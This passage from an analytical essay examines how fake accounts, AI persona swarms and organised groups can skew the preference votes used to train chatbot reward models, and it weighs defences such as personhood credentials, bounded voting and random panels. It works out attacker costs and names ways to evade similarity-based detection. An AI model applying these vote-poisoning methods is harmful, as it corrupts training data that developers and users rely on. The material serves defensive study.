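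Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did look for an effect on opinion. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times around the 2016 election and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. Just 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

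That result is reassuring about voters but less informative about machine learning. A person can ignore a post or may already agree with it, whereas a reward model trained on pooled votes learns from every vote the developer keeps, so a campaign can change the vote count the model learns from without changing anyone's mind.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter's list of trending topics was one such count. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how operators in Turkey put slogans and advertisements on it. Hundreds of accounts posted the chosen phrase at about the same moment, each surrounding it with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and deleted the tweets minutes later. Twitter's algorithm counted the tweets without checking whether they still existed, so the phrase trended anyway, and people who clicked on it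 saw no sign of the attack.

Many of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the operators had stolen. To see how this worked, Elmas and colleagues signed up an account of their own for a scheme that promised free followers. The operators used the account to post 563 tweets in six months.

The researchers found that 108,682 accounts promoted 19,485 different phrases in this way between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of the daily top five in Turkey and nearly 20% of the top ten worldwide. The researchers estimate that about 95% of attacks on hashtags got the phrase onto the trends list. Phrases typically reached the list within about five minutes, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

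The study measures success at changing the ranking, but not whether the fake trends changed anyone's opinion. Public reaction varied. Popular users picked up and spread a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election. A slogan telling Syrians to get out caused a public argument. An advertisement for a café attracted only the operators' own accounts.

The election slogan is the closest of these to an amplified preference, since the candidate had real supporters. But the planted tweets were gibberish and didn't copy anything those supporters had written. The attack worked because the algorithm counted tweets containing the phrase, regardless of what else they said. A reward model trained on bare thumbs-up votes is similarly limited to the information in those votes.

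### Millions of comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

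Fake comments came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. A 19-year-old student used automated software and made-up names to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million fake comments against repeal.

The industry group had hired companies to collect comments from real people by offering prizes such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), those companies instead invented the comments and attached real consumers' names without their consent. One company took the names from a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

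Many people sincerely supported each side, so both campaigns exaggerated real support. But a stolen name attached to an opinion is not evidence of what that person thinks. The industry's comments used real people's names, so checking that those people existed would not have caught the fraud, but asking them whether they had written the comments would have.

According to Arbel, the industry campaign's internal documents describe its aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigation counted comments and traced their sources, but the published accounts don't measure whether the comments influenced the decision. The outcome suggests that volume didn't decide it, since the FCC repealed the rules even though fake comments for keeping them outnumbered fake comments for repeal by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million. Unlike an ordinary reward model, officials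 can disregard a large volume of comments.

Investigators caught this fraud partly because it was crude. Soon after the report came out, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI could write comments that seemed genuine at the same scale.

### Personas run by AI

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes what such campaigns could become. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas. They could like one another's posts and promote the same idea in communities that rarely overlap, creating what the researchers call a synthetic consensus.

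This would weaken the assumption, behind both polls and preference learning, that people judge independently. A crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but this depends on that independence. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a swarm provides many apparent judgements that all come from one source. The Bradley–Terry formula treats these judgements as independent.

Swarms would also be harder to catch than the Turkish accounts. Detectors of coordination usually look for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence, but AI agents can post at different times, use local slang and write each message from scratch. In the recommender experiments described earlier, detectors missed most of the fake accounts run by coordinated AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues add that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts too, and that attackers could train swarms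 to imitate its statistical patterns.

Much of the article is a forecast. Its evidence from real elections concerns simpler material, such as deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The researchers cite a finding that Russian accounts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout in 2016, but argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that human operators faced. That is plausible, but cheaper posts don't necessarily persuade more people. The case is stronger for votes on a chatbot's answers, where an attacker has to influence only the training process.

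Operators already appear to be targeting AI training through web text. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that gathers text for training language models. Such text enters training before preference votes do, but it could still help an amplifier by making the model more likely to give the answers that planted votes then reward.

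Evidence about campaigns that use feedback itself is weaker. Meta's researchers mentioned some adversarial feedback from users, but those users may not have acted together. The vote rigging on chatbot comparison sites took place in simulations.

### When the supporters are real

These rules about false identity don't apply to real people who organise under their own names, but Facebook has acted against some of them for other reasons. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021), the company announced that it had removed accounts, pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions, for repeatedly breaking its rules on health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Their operators used both authentic and duplicate accounts. Facebook did not ban all Querdenken content.

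Meta (2021) also removes networks that engage in "brigading", working together to harass or silence people with mass comments or posts. Announcing the Querdenken decision, a Facebook director told reporters that the company had to distinguish harmful networks from "people who organically come together to organize for social change", SpaceDaily reported. Both policies rely on harm to other people or broken content rules, so neither helps with a crowd of polite, sincere users who all press thumbs-up on the same kind of answer.

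Some researchers think such crowds are a good thing. They study algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a system that learns from it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2023. In their framework, a collective controls a share α of the training data, and its members follow an agreed strategy. The developer trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data. The collective succeeds to the extent that the trained system does what the members want.

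One strategy that Hardt and colleagues tested is to plant a signal, such as an unusual feature in members' data, and pair it with the outcome the members want. A simple case shows why a small group can succeed. Suppose a classifier learns from a million records, and 200 members add an unusual phrase to theirs. If one in 10,000 of the other records happens to contain the phrase, that makes about 100 records. The members outnumber them two to one, so a classifier that learns the most common outcome for that phrase will side with the members. In general, if ξ is the share of other people's records that contain the signal, the members form a majority among records with the signal when

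α > (1 − α)ξ

The size of the whole dataset matters little if the signal is rare enough, as with the rarely judged question about coughs.

Many members of a real collective may leave the work to others, since they benefit whether or not they take part. *Crowding Out The Noise* lists this problem, known as free-riding, among the difficulties that research on algorithmic collective action has found. An operator of fake accounts doesn't face it because they control every account.

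Collectives can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on language classification and recommendation. In some cases, a group that would have achieved nearly 100% of its aim alone achieved only about 25% when another group acted too. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. Most of the theory still assumes a single collective, although a campaign for herbal remedies could easily provoke another for medicines.

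### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how well a small group of music fans could promote a little-known artist. They used a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. It takes the first songs of a playlist and suggests what should come next. They trained it on a million playlists that American Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017. To simulate the fans, they picked playlists at random and inserted one new song into each.

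Under what the researchers call an authenticity constraint, each fan could make only one edit to a playlist, so the main choice was where to put the song. Always putting it in the same early position had almost no effect. The best method for a small group was to put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so the recommender had little data on what should follow them, and a single example could determine its prediction.

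A larger group did better by concentrating on popular songs. Its members found the most common song in their playlists and put the new song just before it, so that many of them taught the recommender to suggest the new song in similar situations.

The researchers measured amplification as

(share of new playlists for which the system recommends the song) / (share of training playlists the fans control)

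given that nobody had the song before. A value of 1 means that the song is recommended in proportion to the fans' numbers. The table gives the averages for three sizes of group, with the last column worked out from the formula.

| Playlists the fans control | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | New playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
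| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Groups with as few as 60 playlists, or less than 0.01% of the data, achieved an amplification of up to 25. This gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Rare songs are hardly ever recommended, so 40 times as many is still a small share. With 60 playlists in a million, an amplification of 25 means the system suggests the song for about 0.15% of new playlists, though that may still matter a great deal to an unknown musician.

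The fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this without the platform's data. The researchers used public play counts collected from Spotify in 2024 to guess which songs had been rare several years earlier. With these guesses, a group with 1% of the playlists still got more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced one that the listener would have found relevant. No artist suffered much more than the others. A company that checked only the overall quality of its recommendations would therefore probably notice nothing.

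The recommender would respond the same way if all 60 playlists belonged to a record label. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use their methods for private gain, and that famous artists could use them to become more dominant. They leave open how to discourage these uses.

An organised group of chatbot users could copy the method by voting on subjects that few others have judged. The size of the effect wouldn't carry over, because the recommender learns what follows each song, while a reward model learns which answers people prefer.

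### Where mobilising becomes manipulating

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 prefer the herbal answer. A thousand users vote unprompted, and 50 of them choose it. A herbalists' association then openly emails its members, and 188 of them who use the chatbot each add one vote for the herbal answer. The developer receives 238 herbal votes out of 1,188, the same numbers as when a seller plants 188 accounts. Every vote now comes from a different person and reflects a real preference, but the herbal share is still 20% when only 5% of users prefer that answer.

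Requiring every account to belong to a real person would let the association's members vote and keep the seller's accounts out, without the company having to judge anybody's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues favour checks on provenance and coordination because they spare platforms from deciding what is true. But a real person may not have chosen the vote made in their name, as happened with the stolen accounts in Turkey and the borrowed names at the FCC. The seller could also pay 188 real people to vote. Requiring proof that a user is human creates other problems, because millions of people lack identity documents and dissidents may need to stay anonymous.

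A rule that views must be sincere would exclude people who vote only for money, which suits preference learning because a paid vote reveals little about what the voter wants from a chatbot. But a developer can't observe sincerity, and the rule wouldn't stop one enthusiast from voting a million times. The student who sent 7.7 million comments may well have believed in net neutrality. Sincerity is also hard to define for the music fans. They may love the song, yet they put it after the rarest track in a playlist to promote it, whether or not the two songs go well together. The limit of one edit keeps the playlist pleasant to listen to, but it doesn't make the song's position sincere.

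If the association discloses that it asked for the votes, the developer can take that into account without guessing at motives. The broadband group's campaign hid the industry's involvement, and public officials might have read the comments differently if they had known who was paying. Schroeder and colleagues also see a use for openly disclosed AI tools that help people take part in politics despite a language barrier or a lack of time. However, a thumbs-up doesn't record who suggested it, and a disclosed vote will count fully in training a reward model unless the developer lowers its weight. If the developer does that, honest organisers lose influence to secretive ones.

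Counting each person only once is the most direct remedy for false headcounts. It would reduce the student's 7.7 million comments to one and the seller's 200 accounts to one, without anyone having to ask what they believe. It wouldn't change the herbalists' result, because their members voted only once and the 20% comes from who turned up. It also doesn't guarantee equal influence. In the playlist study, 200 fans who placed the song at random got no recommendations, while 200 who coordinated got it recommended for nearly one new playlist in 200.

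The herbalists' campaign satisfies all four rules, so whether the developer should accept its votes depends on what the developer wants to learn from them. If the developer wants to know what share of users prefer herbal advice, the extra votes are misleading, and a random sample of users would give a better answer. But the developer may also want to know what matters to people, which an ordinary pooled reward doesn't measure. The poorer students in the earlier example, whose chatbot had learned not to mention Pell Grants, would have a good reason to organise, and the developer would learn something from their extra votes that a representative sample might miss. The developer would still not hear from people who care just as much but have no association to email them.

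## Defences that limit how much each account or group counts

A developer can restrict an amplifier by limiting how much each account, person or group counts. Unlike content filters, these limits don't require distinguishing copied votes from honest ones. They can still reduce a sincere minority's influence, and many work only if the developer knows how many people are behind the accounts.

### Limits on each account

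The simplest rule counts one vote per account on each question. Its effect on the herbal example depends on how many accounts the seller used to cast the 188 copies. If ten accounts cast them all, the rule leaves ten copies, and the herbal share falls from 20% to 5.9%, close to the true 5%. If 188 accounts cast one each, the share stays at 20%.

The seller therefore has to buy accounts, which are cheap. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37. At that price, 188 accounts cost about $258, and the 901 that would be enough to win the herbal question cost about $1,234.

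*Personhood credentials* (2024) explains that asking for a unique email address or phone number reduces duplicate accounts, but neither is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. It also describes a network of fake accounts that only reposts what real people have written. Tools that detect AI-generated text would not flag these reposts or copied votes.

A stricter rule could limit each account's votes across all questions. That would have shrunk the very long profiles in the film recommender experiments, but it would also reduce the influence of a small group of honest people who vote a lot.

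### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every such rule that also treats all options alike and never makes anyone worse off for voting. With some fixed probability, each of these rules ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers. If even one voter disagrees, it tosses a coin between the two.

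With 950 votes for the medicine and 50 for the herbal answer, such a rule gives the herbal answer half the time. This protects the minority, but nearly everyone else gets the answer they voted against half the time. Copies can't raise the herbal answer's share, though one sincere dissenter would have had the same effect as all 50.

Similar limits apply when a vote can select several options at once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó for rules that resist both false names and misreporting. Under these rules, an option needs either one vote or unanimous support to be selected. If a chatbot used the one-vote version to decide which remedies to list, repeating a real preference from extra accounts would have no effect, but anyone could add a useless remedy with one account.

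The outlook improves if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let everyone vote once for free and charge c for each further vote, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If option A leads option B by a votes to b, and B has at least one vote, their rule picks A with probability

min(1, ½ + c(a − b))

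An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. Suppose winning the herbal question is worth $1,000 to the seller and an account costs $1.37, so c is 0.00137. The medicine leads by 900 votes, which makes it certain to win, and the seller's first 535 copies don't change that. After that, each copy costs $1.37 and raises the seller's chance of winning by 0.00137, which is worth $1.37. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the chance of this rule picking the majority's choice approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

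The developer has to know how much winning is worth, however. If it is worth $100,000 to the seller, a rule that removes the incentive to buy votes picks the medicine only about 51% of the time. Several people who want the same result can also share the cost. The best rule that resists such groups uses

min(1, ½ + c(1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1)))

Even when winning is worth only $1,000, this picks the medicine about 50.4% of the time, although 95% of voters want it.

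### Proof that each account is a person

A developer could instead limit each person to one vote. *Personhood credentials* proposes a scheme in which an issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, then gives them one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one, and the website can check that nobody has used it there already. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website, so companies can't combine their records about that person. A chatbot company could allow one voting account per credential without learning who the voters are. The limit applies per issuer, though, so a company that accepts credentials from three issuers might let one person open three accounts.

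World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already runs a large scheme of this kind. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the company encrypts the result in a form it can't read and keeps no central database of individuals. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America.

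World also accepts selfies and government identity documents, and each company that uses the system chooses which check to require. *Personhood credentials* warns that AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, so the choice of check matters. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported that full "Proof of Human" still required a visit to an Orb. Zoom and several financial companies were adopting the technology that month, according to Nusca. These reports mention uses in video calls, digital signatures, dating profiles and concert tickets, but not in votes on chatbot answers.

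Real people can pass the check and then do what someone pays them to do. Sherwood News' *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* relays a report that a group in Berlin paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to enrol and hand over the cryptocurrency World gave new users. The organisers wanted the money, but they could have asked for votes in the same way. ID Tech Wire's *Brazil Bans World ID Crypto Program* reports that Brazil's data protection agency ordered the company behind World to stop offering cryptocurrency to people who enrol, from January 2025. The order removes one inducement, but a supplement seller could still offer another.

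Identities may also be for sale. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* describes claims that traders were offering iris scans for less than $30, though it was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. World said it had no problem with black-market scans but had detected several hundred cases of fraud involving its digital identities. If a working identity did cost $30, 188 of them would cost $5,640, about 22 times the price of the Gmail accounts. That would deter a prankster more than a company with a product to sell. *Personhood credentials* recommends making holders prove their identity again from time to time. This makes stolen or resold credentials less useful, but it doesn't affect people who keep their credential and sell their votes.

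Today, this protection could exclude most honest users. If enrolment among the 1,000 honest voters matched North America's, only two or three of them could vote, and probably none of the 50 who prefer the herbal answer. Enrolment could also differ between groups. For example, people who distrust medicines might be less willing to let a company scan their eyes.

### Limiting how far one voter can move a score

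A developer who can't verify who is behind each account can still limit how much any one account changes the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each option's score by at most L. An attacker with F accounts can then move a score by at most F × L.

An ordinary average fails this test, because one extreme score can move it a long way. The median, which is the middle score, resists extreme values but also fails, because a single vote can decide it when voters are evenly split or nobody else has voted. Allouah and colleagues add a pull towards zero. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the voters' scores, their regularised median is the number z that minimises

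z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however extreme that score is, while the first term pulls z back towards zero more strongly the further away it is. In the table, people who want the herbal answer score it +1, everyone else scores it −1, and L is 0.1.

| Votes on the herbal answer | Average | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
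| 50 for, 950 against | −0.90 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, plus 188 copies | −0.60 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, plus 901 copies | 0.00 | +1 | +0.1 |
| One copy, no honest votes | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Ten copies, no honest votes | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The 188 copies have no effect on either median, but neither do the 50 sincere voters. The regularised version mainly helps in close contests and on subjects that hardly anyone has judged, which would otherwise be the easiest to attack. In those cases, the attacker needs about ten accounts to get the effect that one has on a plain median.

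A smaller L gives more protection but requires more honest votes. Allouah and colleagues built a full voting system, Mehestan, which also adjusts for the fact that some people give more extreme scores than others. They proved that it recovers a ranking everyone agrees on once the number of voters per option exceeds

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

If L is 0.1 and the largest gap is four times the smallest, that comes to 1,280 voters per option, which is enough for a guarantee. Fewer may be enough in practice, but preference datasets often have only one to five votes per comparison.

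In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 options, setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan much more accurate under attack and only slightly less accurate otherwise. The attackers all submitted the same random scores, so they weren't copying anyone's preferences.

### Trust and vouching on Tournesol

Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, combines a limit on each user's influence with a partial identity check. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system gives full trust to users whose email address is hard to obtain in bulk, such as one from the World Health Organization. Trusted users can give others some trust by vouching for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one newcomer gives that person about 0.13 of a vote. If a fully trusted user is corrupt, their vouches can add at most four votes'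 worth of trust, no matter how many fake accounts they vouch for.

Users without enough trust can vote too, but the system limits the total extra weight it gives them on each video to

2 + 10% of the weight of the trusted users who judged it

Suppose a chatbot company used this limit on the herbal question and treated the weights as votes. If all 1,000 honest voters were trusted, the 188 copies would have a combined weight of 102. The herbal share would then be 13.8% instead of 20%, and adding more accounts wouldn't raise it.

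A real chatbot would have far fewer trusted users. If 100 of the honest voters were trusted, including five of the herbal voters, the 188 copies would raise the herbal share to only 6.8%. But each of the 900 untrusted honest users would count for about a hundredth of a vote. If none of the 50 herbal voters were trusted, their share would be about 0.6% even without an attack. Whoever decides which email addresses to trust can therefore change a rare preference's share more than the attacker does.

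The fixed allowance of 2 also lets untrusted accounts outweigh trusted ones on a video that only one or two trusted users have judged. The regularised scoring keeps their effect small even then. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so a weight of 2.2 can move the score by at most about 0.22 in the final step.

Tournesol has used the system since September 2023, and by September 2024 more than 10,000 active users had supplied over 190,000 comparisons. This shows that bounded voting can run on a public website, but not how well it withstands real attacks. Hoang and colleagues tested resistance in simulations, where the untrustworthy users wanted the opposite of what most honest users wanted. Tighter limits helped when many users were untrustworthy, and looser ones gave more accurate scores when most were honest.

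### Why rules against lying don't stop copying

Another line of research tries to stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, one who values only brevity and one who values only warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 to the two annotators together and B is worth ¾, so a rule that adds up their preferences picks A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the false report cancels out the second annotator's preference, and the rule picks B. The first annotator's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

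Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that some existing RLHF methods allow this kind of gain, including one that trains for the worst-off annotator. They also proved that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents such gains completely, can in the worst case give people only 1/k of the total benefit that the best model would provide. This is because such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options, whatever everyone else wants.

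Their compromise learns a separate reward for each annotator and takes the median of each of the reward's parameters. It then picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic reading of the uncertain estimates. Under extra assumptions about which models are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator judges more comparisons. The loss to the average person also shrinks, but part of the bound on that loss grows in proportion to

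k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of reward parameters and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. To keep that part constant while doubling the number of annotators, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each. Most chatbot users give far too little feedback for that.

These results don't solve amplification, because copies report a real preference accurately. Wagman and Conitzer point out that even a simple majority vote between two options is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a fixed set of annotators who represent the population. Copies violate that assumption, and once they outnumber everyone else, they also control the median.

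The median can also fail people who care a great deal. If 950 users value some information at 0 and 50 value it at 20, the average is 1 but the median is 0. The poorer students who needed to hear about Pell Grants would lose out in the same way.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, pay people according to how their reported preferences affect everyone else's costs. They proved that people gain little from lying once the planner has asked each of them enough questions, and tested the method in a numerical study of local electricity markets. The proof also assumes that the set of participants is fixed. On a chatbot, payments could attract people who would open several accounts.

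### Discounting accounts that vote alike

If many accounts behave alike, a developer can treat them as partly repeating one another. FoolsGold does this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their updates. As Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, describe it, the method compares the history of updates from every pair of participants. It bases each participant's weight on

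1 − (similarity to the most similar other participant)

and then adjusts the weights, partly to spare honest participants who happen to resemble others.

The same idea could work well on votes if the attacker is careless. Suppose the seller copies the complete voting histories of the 50 herbal users, and every honest user's history is unique. If the developer gives each distinct history a total weight of one, the 238 herbal accounts count as 50, which restores the true share of 5%. But if the developer has only the votes on the herbal question, the rule would produce the same false tie as deduplication.

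An attacker can defeat exact matching by varying each account's history slightly. The developer can discount similar accounts too, but this reduces the influence of honest people who agree with each other. Members of a small religious community, for example, may vote alike on hundreds of questions because they share a way of life. They would count for less than the same number of people with nothing in common.

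An attacker could also use the discount to exclude honest participants. Under FoolsGold's basic score, a participant whose history exactly matches another's gets no weight. If three honest people have judged a question about coughs, an attacker who knows their histories could open three accounts that imitate them, which might remove all three people from the count. The attacker's other accounts could then decide the result.

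Werthenbach and Pouwelse improved on FoolsGold for networks without a central server, and found that attackers did better with fewer fake participants. Their attackers mislabelled images or planted triggers, and didn't copy honest participants. FoolsGold also compares every pair of participants, so it slows down quickly as participants are added. The 1,188 accounts in the herbal example make about 705,000 pairs, and a million accounts would make about 500 billion.

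### Requiring agreement across camps

A bridging rule rewards what people approve of across their usual divisions. On X, formerly Twitter, users propose notes that add context to posts, and the Community Notes system favours notes that people who usually disagree find helpful. Hoang and colleagues compare this to how Tournesol scores each video, using roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. A video therefore needs support from about 80% of the weighted votes to do well.

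On the herbal question, this makes promotion much harder. If users again score each answer +1 or −1, and the pull towards zero is left out, the seller needs 3,751 copies to raise the herbal answer's 20th percentile to +1, compared with 901 under a majority rule.

Blocking the medicine is far easier. The same rule gives the medicine a score of −1 once more than 20% of voters oppose it, which takes 188 copies. Neither answer then has broad support, so the chatbot gives the developer's default response, perhaps a suggestion to see a pharmacist. An attacker who likes that response, or only wants to hurt a competitor, needs about a fifth as many accounts as under a majority rule.

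An attacker can also pretend to belong to both camps. The Russian accounts described earlier posed as members of opposing political groups, and a seller could create accounts that vote like medicine users on everything except cold remedies. These accounts would be partly fabricated, since few real people have that combination of views, but the rule would count their votes as evidence of broad agreement.

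Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 Wired report on claims that disinformation groups had infiltrated Community Notes and were coordinating their votes, but they don't say how many notes this affected. They also cite research that found the notes appeared too slowly to reduce the spread of misinformation, and waiting for agreement between camps takes time. A more basic problem for sincere minorities is that a view held by 5% of people will rarely win 80% support, even when it harms nobody.

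### Checking open votes against a random panel

The developer can also separately measure how common a preference is by inviting a random sample of users to answer the same question. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 honest users, suppose 1,000 of them vote unprompted and so do all 188 of the seller's accounts. The seller then controls about 16% of the votes but only 0.2% of the accounts, so a random panel of 400 would contain fewer than one of the seller's accounts on average.

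If 20 of the 400 panellists choose the herbal answer, the developer can adjust the open votes to match. The weight for each side is

(share in the panel) / (share in the open votes)

This gives each herbal vote a weight of about 0.25 and each medicine vote about 1.19, which returns the herbal share to 5% and the reward gap to −2.94. If 20% of users really did prefer the herbal answer, about 80 of the 400 panellists would choose it and the weights would stay close to 1. The panel is large enough to tell these cases apart, since 20 herbal choices out of 400 suggests a true share of roughly 3–7%.

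The panel works only if invitations are random and most people accept them. If only a tenth of honest users accepted but all of the seller's accounts did, those accounts would make up nearly 2% of the panel. The developer should also choose the panel by a fixed public rule, for the same reason that such rules help against a collector who assigns annotators selectively.

A panel can miss very rare preferences entirely. If only 0.5% of users hold a view, a panel of 400 has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and the adjustment would give their open votes a weight of zero. Reweighting also removes the extra votes that the herbalists' association gathered openly, along with any information in those votes about how much its members cared.

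Even a perfectly accurate panel determines only how much influence a group has. If the panel measures how many people want herbal advice in general, the developer still has to use the open votes to learn which herbal answers those people prefer. The seller's 188 accounts cast 79% of the votes on the herbal side, so they could steer the group's 5% influence towards the seller's product. The developer could instead ask the 20 panellists who want herbal advice, but they could judge only a small fraction of the prompts that users send.

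## Training methods that protect minorities and what they offer an attacker

Ordinary RLHF already serves minorities badly, and most defences against copied votes reduce their influence further. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on simulated votes from two groups with conflicting tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's votes with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but accuracy fell to 42%, below chance, when the other group was ten times as large.

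Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to protect minority preferences. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims. A chatbot can mention every view that people actually hold, follow a particular view when someone asks for it, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. An attacker who adds copies of a rare preference to the training data would get a different result under each aim. If the chatbot lists every view, copies might get a view onto the list, but further copies would add nothing. If it follows views on request, copies mainly affect the people who make the request. If it matches the population's shares, each added copy raises the view's share of the answers.

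### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues train the chatbot for whichever group likes its answers least. If R_u is the reward model for group u, the objective is

maximise (lowest average R_u of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The sizes of the groups don't appear in it.

Developers rarely know which group a voter belongs to, so the method sorts people by their votes. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each person to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on its members' votes, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the chatbot, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

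In a test on 60 simulated users, half from each group, the sorting placed everyone correctly after four rounds. The test doesn't show whether the sorting would find a group that makes up only 5% of users.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. The developer supplies each voter's group, and training minimises the loss for the group that the model currently fits worst. *APPA* (2026) aims to do less harm to the other groups by giving more weight to groups whose past rewards were low. It improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most set-ups its overall results were better than those of a rule that considers only the worst-off group. The developer doesn't need access to the raw votes, which helps privacy, but without them the developer couldn't check for duplicates.

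### An example with three groups

No published experiment seems to have tested these methods on copied votes, so I worked out the following example from their rules. Suppose 1,000 users score three answers about a cold from 0 to 10, and a given score means the same thing for everyone.

| Group | People | Medicine | Waiting | Herbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer medicine | 700 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Prefer waiting | 250 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
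| Prefer herbal | 50 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If the developer adds up everyone's scores, the medicine wins with 8,250 points, against 6,750 for waiting and 4,300 for the herbal answer. Each copy of a herbal user adds 10 points to the herbal answer and none to the medicine, so the attacker needs 396 copies to win.

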